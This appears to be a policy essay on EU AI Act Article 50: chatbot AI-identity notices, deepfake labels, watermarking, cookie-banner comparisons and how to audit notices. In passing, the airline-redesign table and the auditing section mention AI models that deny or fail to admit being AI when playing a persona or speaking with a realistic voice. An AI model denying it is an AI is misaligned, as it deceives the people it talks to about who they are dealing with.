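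Cookie enforcement mostly improved the parts of banners that regulators could see. AI notices will probably follow the same pattern, improving first on the chatbots and image generators that an inspector can open and test.

### Why businesses make banners prominent and AI labels faint

A website funded by advertising needs visitors to answer its cookie banner, so it has good reason to obstruct the page with the banner and make "accept" the easiest way to dismiss it. The business benefits if people see the banner, but not if they think about it for long.

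A business may do better if nobody notices its AI label, because disclosure can reduce trust and perhaps engagement. Some existing designs fit this incentive, such as Instagram's labels inside post descriptions and the small type on some chatbots. These designs don't prove a motive, since designers also prefer uncluttered screens, but labels are likely to shrink towards the minimum that regulators will accept.

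Cookie banners and AI labels tend to fail in opposite ways, so regulators will need to look for different faults. They check a banner by comparing its "accept" and "reject" buttons, but for an AI label they have to ask whether an ordinary person would see it.

People may ignore a label because they are tired of it or because it is too faint to notice. These problems are easy to confuse, but people who are tired of a label noticed it at first, while people miss a faint one from the first day. Showing the label less often might help with tiredness, but it would not make a faint label easier to notice.

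A company also has the most reason to hide an AI notice when the notice would be most useful, because trust seems to fall mainly when people learn something new from it. A company loses nothing by disclosing that an obvious text chatbot is a chatbot, but it could lose callers' goodwill by disclosing that the voice they took for a member of staff is synthetic. If this reasoning is right, businesses will comply most willingly when people already know they are dealing with AI, and a high overall compliance rate could hide failures to notify people who don't know.

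Some businesses advertise their use of AI, and others will disclose it because they fear losing more trust if they are exposed. A higher chance of exposure would therefore do more to improve compliance with AI labels than it did with cookie banners, because most visitors never find out that a website has ignored their refusal.

### The argument over the analogy

Before the rules took effect, the technology industry association CCIA warned of user fatigue and "banner blindness" if companies had to label everything from spell-checked emails to photos with a filter (*AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes*, 2025). CCIA represents companies that must comply, and as it turned out, neither example would normally need a label. Users could still tire of labels if companies label too much out of caution.

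In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026), who teaches computing and studies deepfake detection, expects people to have learned to scroll past AI labels by the time one matters, for example during an election. Irfan wants regulators to demand evidence that people understand the labels, rather than require fewer of them.

Irfan also lists failures unrelated to tiredness. Labels may look different on each platform, so people must keep relearning what they mean. People who use screen readers may not be able to read the labels. People may also assume that anything without a label is genuine. Requiring fewer labels would not solve the first two problems and could make the third worse, because more AI-made content would circulate without a label.

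The European Commission worries more about missing labels than about too many labels, because people need the information to protect themselves from deception. The Commission and CCIA could settle much of their disagreement by measuring how much each extra label reduces the attention people pay to the others, but nobody has done so for AI labels.

The comparison with cookie banners probably exaggerates how much AI notices will annoy people. Much of the public's irritation with banners comes from having to deal with them before reading a page, whereas a label in the corner of a video blocks nothing and requires no click. But such a label is also easy to overlook, as the browser padlock is, so many people will probably ignore AI notices as they do cookie banners. The comparison is most useful for predicting the behavior of businesses, which can be expected to treat any notice in whatever way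 suits their income.

### A forecast for each duty in Article 50

The following forecasts are untested inferences from the evidence on cookie banners, food warnings and AI notices. The percentages are rough thresholds, chosen so that later evidence can prove the forecasts wrong.

*Chatbots, Article 50(1).* As long as text chatbots remain easy to recognise, most established companies will display the notice, and it will hardly change what their customers do. It is inexpensive to add, does little damage to trust in these companies, and tells people what they already know. A trial with a company's real customers would refute this prediction if the notice changed the share who left or asked for a human by five percentage points or more. For realistic telephone voices, notices should be missing more often and have a larger effect when callers hear them. The prediction about telephone voices would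 be wrong if callers who had believed they were talking to a person carried on just as before once they knew.

People don't see the machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2), so they can't tire of them as they can of cookie banners. Once a company adds marking to an image generator, every file the tool makes from then on is marked. Authorities can also test the tools directly. If they do, nearly all files from the most popular tools should carry a mark by the end of 2027. Far fewer posts will carry one unless platforms stop removing the marks, and people who want to deceive will move to tools that don't add any. This forecast is wrong if authorities run such tests and more than one in five files from the ten most popular tools still has no mark by then, or if most marks survive uploading even though platforms haven't changed their practices.

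*Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3).* Shoppers have almost no way of knowing that a camera is reading their facial expressions, so this notice gives people more new information than any of the others. They will also see it too rarely to tire of it. But outsiders can't tell whether a camera without a notice is running the software, and a business may lose customers by admitting that it is. Unless authorities inspect premises, many businesses will leave out the notice and few people will complain. This prediction would be wrong if an inspection of businesses known to have bought such software found that most had put up a notice without any pressure. Where notices appear, some shoppers will probably go elsewhere if another shop is close by, but people calling their own insurer will mostly stay on the line. If shoppers with an easy alternative also ignored the notice,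 new information would matter less than the Chilean results suggest.

*Deepfakes and public-interest text, Article 50(4).* Readers will see few labels on articles, because most publishers will rely on the exception for human review. Some publishers will review articles carefully, but others will only glance at them, just as some Chilean manufacturers cut their sugar only to the legal limit. The forecast would be wrong if news organisations with editors available to review AI-written articles commonly labelled them instead.

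Organisations with a reputation to protect will mostly add a small label to their deepfakes, and people who intend to deceive will add none. The share of deepfakes on sensitive subjects that carry a label will therefore rise well above the third that researchers found in August 2026 only if platforms get better at detecting AI content. If it rose to two-thirds and creators added most of the labels, that would show that this forecast underestimates how many people the duty persuades. If platforms put large labels on much of what people scroll through, viewers should pay less attention to the labels within a few weeks. A study that followed the same viewers for a month and found no decline in attention would count against this prediction and the fatigue argument behind it.

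## What should an AI transparency notice look like?

If businesses shrink their AI notices to whatever regulators will accept, the minimum standard will determine what most people see. The AI Act requires only that the information be "clear and distinguishable". The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines add some detail for all four Article 50 duties. A voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, goes further on AI labels and machine-readable marking.

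### What the Commission accepts on a chatbot

Providers can choose their own format for an AI-identity notice, but the guidelines contain examples of what works and what doesn't.

| Notice | Enough on its own? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", near the box where people type | Yes | Plain, specific and close to where people are looking |
| A first message in which the chatbot identifies itself as AI | Yes | People read it before they reply |
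| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken at the start of a call | Yes | Callers have nothing to look at |
| A permanent "AI" badge or coloured frame | Best used alongside text | Visible throughout, but says little |
| A distinctive tone on a call | No | Callers may not know what it means |
| The word "assistant" | No | It could describe a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It doesn't identify which ones |
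| "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) | No | It names a technology without explaining that no human is there |
| A statement in the terms and conditions | No | Few people read them |

"AI-powered assistant", one of the accepted examples, is ambiguous because a caller could take it to mean an employee who uses AI software. Adding "not a person" removes the doubt and takes less than a second to say.

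The Commission also expects a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose whom they are acting for. An agent phoning a restaurant, for example, should identify itself as an AI and name the customer who wants the table. An ordinary chatbot does not have to disclose whose interests it serves.

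The guidelines warn against habituation, or "banner blindness", and advise providers to keep notices in proportion to the situation. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Riskier settings will probably need reminders. The Commission's long list of these settings includes chatbots that deal with children, older people or people with low literacy; companion chatbots; advice on money, insurance, law or health; and complaints handling, which is a large part of what customer-service chatbots do. Read literally, the list could make reminders the norm.

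### How far the "obvious" exception reduces the number of notices

To use the exception for obvious AI, a provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience. It must then judge whether an average member of that whole group would recognise that it is AI. The European Commission wants "almost no doubt left", and adds that knowing chatbots exist is different from recognising one.

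Its examples of obvious AI are mostly tools for trained users, such as coding assistants for professional developers, diagnostic systems for doctors, and internal assistants for staff who know how they work. Characters in a single-player video game can also qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform and a lifelike robotic pet do not. The provider can't rely on the exception if a system's likely users include children or people with cognitive disabilities who would find it less obvious that the system is AI.

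This rules out most of the chatbots on which a notice is least informative. In the British persuasion experiment, at least 98% of participants recognised the chatbot as an AI without any notice. At that rate, up to 20,000 of a million airline customers would still be wrong or unsure, and they might include many of the people who most need help. Informing them justifies a line of text that everyone else can skip, but not a pop-up that all million customers have to dismiss. The Commission's narrow exception is therefore easier to defend if the resulting notices are easy to see but interrupt people very little.

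### What the Code of Practice adds for AI labels

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) has two sections. Section 1 is for providers and covers hidden marks. It generally requires images, audio and video to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough by itself. Section 2 is for deployers and covers the labels people see on deepfakes and public-interest text. The Code doesn't cover chatbot notices. Companies can decide on adequate measures for those themselves, according to the Commission's web summary of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

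A label under Section 2 must have the capital letters "AI" as its main visual element. Deployers can design their own label or use one of three free EU icons. The "AI generated" icon is for content made entirely by AI, and the "AI modified" icon is for human-made content that AI has partly changed. The third icon has only the letters "AI", so that deployers can add their own explanation.

The Code's placement rules depend on the medium.

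| Medium | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| Image | On the image, clear of other overlays, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | At the start, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible |
| Audio | A spoken statement at the start, with reminders at least after interruptions in long or live recordings, plus a visible label if there is a screen |
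| Text | At the top, near the headline, or in publication details at the beginning |
| Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work | Somewhere that doesn't spoil it, such as the credits, a ticket or an exhibition leaflet |

The last row contains a small contradiction. People must receive the information by the time they first see the deepfake, yet the Code's examples include end credits.

For everything except artistic work, people must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking anything or paying sustained attention. The guidelines let a company rely on a platform's labelling tool only if the result is clear, so a label that appears only in an Instagram post's description would probably not be enough.

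Any provider or deployer that operates in the EU, or plans to, can sign the section of the Code that applies to it. Suppliers of AI models and marking technology can also sign Section 1. The European Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can expect regulators to check mainly whether they follow the Code, and regulators may count their efforts in their favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

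In September 2026 the European Commission listed 95 signatories for Section 1 and 192 for Section 2. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed Section 1 but not Section 2. The signatories of Section 2 included Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. None of the four social media platforms in the August audit was listed under Section 2, so the companies that control what most viewers see have made no commitment under the Code about how visible labels will be. The platforms had no duty to sign, and the Code only encourages those that do sign to build compliant labels into their upload tools.

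### How well did the EU icons test?

According to the European Commission, researchers tested several icon designs on people in several member states. They measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icons, and how authentic the content seemed. All the designs were easy to notice, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. The Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* states more broadly that adding text improved performance on every measure.

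The Code doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, though it says the findings and method will be public. It also doesn't say whether people saw the icons in a moving social media feed or one at a time. An icon that is easy to spot in a survey may be much harder to spot in a feed, next to a like button, a caption and a video.

Other evidence supports using words in the notice. MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested labels on AI-made video advertisements. TV Tech's *Study* reports that 42% of respondents preferred an icon, but the icon was the least effective label for making people aware that AI had been used. The web design publication Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) advises designers to pair any icon with plain text.

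Despite these results, the Code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages adding "generated" or "modified". A business that wants the least noticeable lawful label can therefore choose the version that did worse in the Commission's own tests. Requiring the extra word would add almost no burden, and it is the most obvious improvement to make when the AI Office next reviews the Code, which it plans to do at least every two years.

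Any words in the notice need translating. The Code defaults to the English abbreviation unless national language law prevents it, so a French reader may see "AI" instead of the familiar "IA". AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, has announced a set of icons in Slovenian. National versions will be slightly less uniform but easier to understand, which seems a good trade because most people will see the label in their own language.

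### Which cookie banner standards have an equivalent?

Privacy regulators have had longer than AI regulators to turn general principles into design rules. In guidance from 2020, France's CNIL told websites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. It also recommended that sites generally remember a visitor's choice, either way, for six months so that the banner wouldn't return on every visit.

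A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board reported in January 2023 on the campaign group noyb's complaints about cookie banners. The vast majority of national authorities considered a banner unlawful if any of its pages had an "accept" button but no way to refuse. They also objected to a refusal link buried in a paragraph with nothing to draw attention to it. They preferred to judge colours banner by banner rather than agree on a general rule, but they gave one clear example of a failure, a refusal button with so little contrast that virtually nobody could read it.

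| Cookie banner standard | Equivalent for an AI transparency notice |
|---|---|
| "Accept" and "reject" equally easy to use | None, because there is nothing to accept |
| No boxes ticked in advance | None |
| Refusal not hidden in small or faint text | The notice itself must not be small or faint |
| Specific information about purposes | Partial: the notice must identify the AI system, but not its purpose |
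| A permanent way to withdraw consent | Partial: a lasting badge lets people check again, but not change anything |
| Remember the answer for months | Almost the opposite: the notice returns with each new session |

An AI notice has no second button to compare it with, so whether it is "clear" becomes a matter of opinion. One remedy would be to compare the notice with the rest of the screen. For example, a rule could require a chatbot's notice to use text at least as large and high-contrast as the messages in the chat. That wouldn't guarantee that anybody read the notice, but it would rule out small grey type.

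### A simple mark or a description of what AI did?

A two-word label is quick to read but can cover very different edits. The European Commission gives two examples of content that should carry the "AI modified" icon. In one, someone has put a politician's face on another person's body in a real photograph. In the other, an estate agent has added AI-made furniture to a photograph of an empty flat. Viewers need to know that the first picture shows something that never happened, and that the furniture in the second isn't in the flat.

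Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argue that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives too little information and can mislead people about how content was made. They want labels to show how much AI contributed. In their advice to the drafters of the Code, they also raised the possibility of a quality label showing how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had. This was partly to keep people from assuming that anything without a label was made by a human.

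More detail can also mislead readers. The timelines explained shared work by journalists and AI better than a short text did, but they distorted readers' impressions of who had done most of it. A percentage would be no better, because it doesn't measure accuracy. An accurate article could be 95% AI-written, and one with an invented quotation from a minister could be almost entirely the work of a human.

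The drafters considered a compromise in which people could click on the icon to learn more. In the second draft of the Code, in March 2026, they told the European Commission that this second layer had promising effects on trustworthiness, but that the technology would not be available to every deployer. The final Code encourages this second layer but does not require it. Few people are likely to click on the icon, judging by how few open cookie settings, so the most important information has to be on the label itself.

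The best short label probably describes the change that could mislead someone. "Furniture added by AI" takes no longer to read than "This image contains AI-modified content" and is far more informative to someone looking for a flat. For a dubbed interview, "Voice translated by AI" would reassure viewers that the interview took place. The Code already permits such labels, since a deployer can put its own words beside the basic icon. Experiments show that people use AI labels to judge whether content is trustworthy, although the European Commission states that labels are not meant to indicate this. The standard icons don't address this problem, but a label that names the altered part gives people less reason to guess about the rest.

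This advice suits honest publishers. Someone who has fabricated a confession is unlikely to write "This never happened", and an automatic system that detects the use of AI in a file may not be able to identify what the AI changed. In those cases, the label "AI generated" is better than no label.

### One notice or repeated reminders?

The European Commission and the American companion-chatbot laws count reminders differently, and the difference depends on how someone uses the chatbot. The table assumes that each law's minimum applies and that the chatbot starts a new session after every break.

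| A day's use of a companion chatbot | EU: once per session | New York: once a day at the start, then every three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six conversations of 20 minutes | 6 notices | 1 notice |
| One conversation of eight hours | 1 notice | 3 notices |

A session-based rule gives the most notices to people who drop in briefly and the fewest to someone who talks to a machine all day. The Commission's advice on reminders for companion chatbots should correct this, but it sets no interval. California requires a reminder every three hours for known minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. This gives the user something to do, unlike a bare statement that the companion is artificial.

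Reminders help people who missed the first notice or joined a live video after it had gone. They seem to add less for people who saw it. In MediaScience's advertising study, as reported by TV Tech, a label in the first three seconds raised awareness of AI by 28%, and a label throughout raised it by 36%. The shorter label therefore achieved over three-quarters of the increase, at least in short advertisements that participants presumably watched from the start.

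Other people saw the notice, understood it and still remember it. In the British chatbot experiment, a banner repeated the AI-identity notice throughout the conversation, and the chatbot remained just as persuasive. Repeating an identical warning also makes people pay less attention to it over time. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta signed the Code while warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in fewer labels because it would have to help display them, but the experiments on habituation support its warning.

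Companion chatbots are a harder case. Someone who has talked to one every evening for a year probably knows that it is software, so they would probably learn nothing from a reminder. The worry is that they have become attached to it anyway. Some public health researchers have also warned that reminders could do harm, because a lonely person who turns to a chatbot for comfort may feel lonelier when reminded mid-conversation that nobody is there. That risk is plausible, particularly for someone in distress, but it is also plausible that long, immersive conversations leave some users unsure what they are talking to.

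Reminders triggered by events make more sense than reminders at fixed intervals. A chatbot should identify itself again when a human hands the conversation back to it, when it switches from typing to a realistic voice, when the user asks, and before the user relies on it for something hard to undo. At those moments the reminder either tells the user something new or comes before a decision. If a user mentions suicide to a companion chatbot, the urgent message is how to reach a person who can help, and the chatbot should say that it is an AI as part of that message instead of in a separate interruption.

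### Rewriting a customer-service notice

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight and handles refunds through a chatbot that has a human name and most of the faults described above. The airline has also instructed the chatbot to offer vouchers before cash.

| Part of the chat | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and picture | "Jane", with a photograph of a smiling woman | "AI chatbot", with a plain symbol | The Commission rejects human-like images that may mislead, and AI models playing a named person admit less often to being AI |
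| First message | "Hi! I'm your virtual assistant. How can I make your day better?" | "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can make mistakes, so check its answers against our refund rules." | "Assistant" could be a job title; a link to the rules gives the traveller a way to act on the warning |
| Small print | "Services on this website use AI", in pale grey at the foot of the page | An "AI" badge beside the typing box, as legible as the messages | The old notice was easy to miss and didn't identify the chatbot |
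| Route to staff | On the fourth page of the help menu | A "Talk to a person" button beside the badge | A traveller who would prefer a human can now find one |
| Refund offer | "Great news! I've found you a €200 voucher", with one large "Accept" button | "This AI system has instructions to offer a voucher before cash", with equal buttons for "Voucher" and "Cash refund" | The traveller learns the chatbot's aim just before a decision |
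| Change of speaker | No message | "Maria, a member of staff, has joined", and later "You are back with the AI system" | In a mixed conversation, people need to know which replies come from AI |

The new first message has 22 words and takes five or six seconds to read. Americans spent about seven seconds on an average cookie banner, so there isn't room for much more. The message appears inside the conversation, not on top of it, and nobody has to dismiss it.

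To follow the guidelines, the airline needs the first three changes, or something like them, and the message when the AI system takes over again. It probably also needs some reminder before the refund offer, since this is complaints handling. The link to the refund rules, the button for reaching staff and the sentence about vouchers go beyond Article 50, and are the parts most likely to change what happens to the traveller. The voucher sentence is based on the experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence, but participants read that disclosure before the conversation, so showing it with the offer is an educated guess.

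The refund offer is the only place where cookie banner standards apply almost unchanged. When a chatbot asks users to make a choice, its owner can hide the option the owner dislikes, just as a website's owner can with a cookie banner. In both cases, the remedy is to give the options equally prominent buttons.

Most of this design won't work on the telephone, because a caller can't glance at a badge. Before the caller starts explaining the problem, the airline would have to say something like "You are speaking to an AI system, not a person. Say 'staff' at any time to reach a person." It should repeat the first sentence if the AI returns after a transfer. The notice matters more for a realistic voice than for the text chatbot, since the caller may have no other clue that it's an AI.

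## How can anyone tell whether a notice works?

The airline's rewritten notice follows the evidence, but nobody will know whether it helps travellers until someone tests it. The test needs a countable measure for each of the five conditions.

### A measurement for each condition

An audit can establish whether notices are *present*. Auditors should count conversations or viewings, not companies, because one large airline without a notice can serve more people than fifty small hotels with one.

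To find out whether people *notice* the message, researchers can track their eyes or question them afterwards. Eye tracking records where people looked, but not whether they took in the words. When questioned, people may misremember. In the British chatbot experiment, almost 30% of those who had seen no notice said they remembered an AI label. Researchers should ask the same question of a group that saw no notice, and correct for false memories. If 60% of people shown a notice say they remember it, and 30% of people who weren't shown one say they do too, then about 43% of those shown the notice actually noticed it, or (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3). The correction assumes that people who missed the notice misremember as often as people who were never shown one.

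Testing *understanding* means asking people what the notice means in practice. "Is a person reading your messages?" is a better question than "Did you understand the notice?", because people often don't realise they have misunderstood. An audit of the design can't replace these questions. OneTrust's banners did better than those of most large suppliers in the 2025 design audit, but Tang and colleagues cite a usability test of OneTrust's cookie settings in which about half of the American and British participants could not make a properly informed decision.

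To tell whether a notice teaches people anything new, researchers need a comparison group that sees no notice, which shows what people would have believed without it. If 90% of that group already know they are talking to an AI, the notice can inform at most 10%. This comparison is cheap and puts an upper limit on the notice's benefit, so it makes sense to run it before paying for eye tracking.

Testing the last condition, being *able to act*, requires watching what people do. A company can count how many customers ask for a human or open the refund rules. But a customer who is happy with the chatbot may do neither, so these counts understate how many could act if they needed to. For a fairer test, researchers could ask recruits to claim a refund from a copy of the chatbot that misstates one of the rules, then count how many check the rule or reach someone who corrects it.

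| Condition | Regulator | Company | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Can try the service and demand records | Can check every conversation in its own logs | Can check public websites and posts, but few phone lines or services behind a login |
| Noticed | Can commission a study | Can test customers or recruits | Can test recruits on a copy of the design |
| Understood | Can commission a study | Can test customers or recruits | Can test recruits on a copy of the design |
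| New | Can commission a comparison or ask for the company's own | Can compare groups of recruits | Can compare groups of recruits |
| Able to act | Can try the route to a human and ask for logs | Can observe real customers | Can observe recruits doing a set task |

Companies have the best data but also the most reason to report only flattering results. A company in the EU also can't legally withhold a required notice from half its customers to test its effect. It can compare two lawful notices on customers, but for a group that sees no notice, it needs consenting study participants or customers in a country without such a rule.

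### Multiplying the five shares

The share of people a notice helps is the product of five shares, each measured only among the people who completed the previous step. The figures below are invented. The first column describes a text chatbot that most customers recognise as AI, and the second describes a realistic telephone voice that most callers take for a person.

| Share | Text chatbot | Realistic voice |
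|---|---|---|
| Conversations that carry the notice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Of those people, the share who notice it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Of those, the share who understand it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Of those, the share who didn't already know | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Of those, the share who can act on it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **People helped** | **1.7%** | **15%** |

The same notice helps about 17,000 of a million customers in the first case and 151,000 in the second. Better design can't change the 0.1 much, because it depends on what customers believed beforehand. Even if everyone noticed and understood the text chatbot's notice, it would help only 4% of them. To help more, the company would have to tell customers something they don't know, such as what it has instructed the chatbot to achieve.

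The phrase "of those" matters because people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may also be the ones who miss the notice. Suppose 60% of all the chatbot's customers notice the message, but only 30% of the customers who don't already know do. Then 5% of the people who notice it didn't already know, instead of 10%, and the notice helps about 0.8% of customers, half as many as before. Multiplying five figures from five separate studies would miss this.

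A single trial could measure the combined effect of the last four steps by comparing the behaviour of people with and without the notice. Suppose 10% of the text chatbot's customers ask for a human without a notice, and everyone the notice helps also asks for one. The notice would raise the figure to 12.1%, and a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the realistic voice, about 65 in each group would be enough. A small study that finds no effect may therefore be good evidence about the voice notice but nearly worthless as evidence about the chatbot notice.

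### How many cases an audit needs

Audits have a similar problem when their samples are small. In risk-related searches, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 14 of 43 deepfakes were labelled, or about 33%. Another sample from the same searches would have given a somewhat different share by chance. The standard error measures how much a share typically varies between samples. It is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n the number of cases, which gives about 7 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, and a version suited to small samples (the Wilson interval) runs from about 20% to 47%.

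To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way, auditors would need 1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 0.05², or about 340 deepfakes. Only 43 of the 400 posts the researchers examined from these searches were deepfakes. At that rate, auditors would have to examine about 3,200 posts to find 340 deepfakes, with two people judging most of the posts. Equally precise figures for each of the four platforms would require nearly 13,000 posts.

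A regulator may care more about whether labelling has improved than about the exact rate. If the true rate rose from a third to two-thirds, a second audit of 43 deepfakes would very probably detect the change. To detect a rise of 10 percentage points with 80% probability, each audit would need about 370 deepfakes.

### Why the true number of AI-made posts is unknown

Nobody can calculate a whole platform's coverage, because nobody knows how many of its posts should have a label. Even in a small sample, annotators probably miss the most convincing fakes. If Rijsbosch and colleagues had overlooked 20 deepfakes in their sample, two of them labelled, the true rate would have been 16 out of 63, or 25%. Examining more posts in the same way would not have corrected this, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance.

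Counting labels alone doesn't show whether they work. Across all 10,722 posts the researchers collected, 34% of those on Instagram had an AI label, compared with 5% on X. Instagram may have shown them more AI content, or X may have labelled a smaller share of its AI content. Newer posts also had labels more often than older ones, which could reflect more AI content, better detection or more disclosure by creators.

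Detection software could check far more posts than people can, but someone would have to measure its error rate on posts whose origin is known. Auditors who upload their own AI-made files know the origin, but their results show only how well a platform handles those files.

Deletions also make auditing harder. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used an automated account to record what TikTok recommended around Germany's 2025 election. By early March, a week after they stopped collecting, 23% of the posts were no longer available, including 46% of the political posts and 21% of the others. Some of the missing posts had already had more than a million views. An auditor who starts a month after an election will therefore miss some of the posts voters saw.

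### What platforms let researchers see

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Most do so through a research API, an interface that lets a program request posts in bulk. Bekavac and Mayer compared the data from these APIs with what the platforms had sent to an ordinary user's browser. Through the APIs, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts that had been sent to the browser.

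Those two figures make access to posts look worse than it now is. Much of TikTok's missing quarter was probably no longer on the platform. Instagram's result reflects a rule that gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in the study.

A more lasting problem for audits of AI labels is that research interfaces supply too little information about each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data and the research interface supplied 100. An earlier comparison for TikTok found 186 and 32. The missing items included some whose names suggest they record whether the platform detected AI content. Because the research interfaces omit the labels that platforms add, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts through ordinary accounts for their 2026 audit.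 They extracted the labels separately for each platform, from its data or the code of its web pages. On X and YouTube, they still couldn't reliably tell whether the creator or the platform had added a label.

The terms of access also make audits hard to check. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through the interface. A researcher who finds an unlabelled deepfake may have to delete the evidence once the deepfake's creator takes it down.

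Regulators have begun to act on researchers' poor access to platform data. The EU's fine against X in December 2025 included 40 million euros for failures to provide it, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) proposes a minimum set of public data that researchers should be able to use, focused on the most influential posts and accounts. For audits of AI labels, that minimum should include whether each post has a label, who added it, when, and whether people can see it without opening the description. Even then, the data would not show whether anyone noticed the label.

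### Chatbots, telephone calls and redesigns

Whether a chatbot shows a notice may depend on the user's country, their device or whether they have used the service before, and a personalised chatbot may also answer the same question differently for different users. One conversation is therefore weak evidence. Auditors need to repeat the test with several invented customer profiles and report how often the notice appeared. Gausen and colleagues have published their test of whether models disclose that they are AI, so a regulator could run it on newer models. But the test uses the researchers' instructions, and a model may behave differently under the instructions of a company such as an airline.

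Trained callers could audit a sample of helplines by noting whether an AI identified itself before they started explaining their problem, and by asking later in the call whether they were speaking to an AI. Calls take time, and an AI with a realistic voice could fool the auditors too if it denied being an AI. A regulator can settle the question by asking the company what answered the call, but an outside researcher depends on the company being willing to answer.

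Frequent redesigns make all these results outdated. YouTube introduced a new detection system three months before the August audit, and a chatbot's owner can change its opening message in minutes. Auditors should save dated screenshots and recordings, and repeat the same test at regular intervals. Several modest audits a year would be more useful than one very large audit of a design no longer in use.

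### What authorities can demand

The national market surveillance authorities that enforce most of Article 50 can see much more than researchers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely and obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, as well as require corrections and impose penalties. If a company has compared several designs for its notice, the authority could ask for the results and quickly learn whether the company had rejected a clearer version.

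The European Commission warns that companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information. A provider that omits an AI-identity notice because its chatbot is obviously an AI must be able to show that it is obvious. The natural way to do so is to test the chatbot on people from its likely audience who have seen no notice. If none of 300 such people mistakes the chatbot for a human, the true share who would is probably below 1%, which seems a reasonable reading of "almost no doubt".

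Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. Where to complain depends on the AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that complaints made through the tool can be in any official EU language but can't be anonymous. A complaint about an airline whose chatbot runs on another company's model would normally have to go to a national authority.

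Some countries had no such authority when the duties began. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, nine member states had designated both main types of authority the Act requires by mid-June 2026, twelve had done so partly or planned to, and six had designated none. Denmark's bill lapsed because of an election in March. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quotes Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, as saying that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

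By September the position looked better. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries and classed only two countries' arrangements as undefined. Denmark does not seem to be one of the two, so either it filled the gap within weeks or the count includes arrangements that were still incomplete. Two-thirds of the countries divide the work between existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance. These regulators know their industries, but few are likely to have tested whether people understand a chatbot's notice.

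### Should companies have to prove that people understand?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a notice is "clear" depends partly on whether people notice and understand it. Researchers can test both, but the guidelines don't specify how many people must notice and understand the notice. A stricter law could set a pass mark and make companies meet it before launch. Signatories to the Code of Practice already make a similar commitment to test their machine-readable marking before they release a system, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The commitments it describes for visible labels cover matters such as design and placement.

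The closest precedent is the testing of medicine leaflets. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients about the package leaflet and to make it reflect the results. Under the Commission's 2009 guideline on readability, a test succeeds if 90% of participants can find a piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it, which is 81% of all participants. But a typical test has only about 20 participants. If 16 of them succeed, the true share of patients who would do so could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Such a test can reveal a confusing sentence, but it can't show that four in five patients will understand the leaflet. In 2017, more than a decade after the requirement began, the Commission reported that the language in leaflets was often too complex.

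Regulators and companies have split the work of testing notices in different ways. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested new mortgage forms on consumers itself and then required lenders to use them. Britain's Consumer Duty requires financial companies to test their customer communications where appropriate. EU food law lets companies add their own graphics to the standard nutrition table only if scientific evidence shows that average consumers understand them.

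There is a strong case for testing a notice before launch when the company would prefer that people miss it. Without a test, the authority has to argue after launch that grey type was too faint, and the delay harms customers. Testing such a short message is also cheap, since about 250 recruits would be enough to estimate an 80% success rate to within 5 percentage points. Because Article 50(1) applies to providers, one software company's test could cover thousands of businesses that rent the same chatbot.

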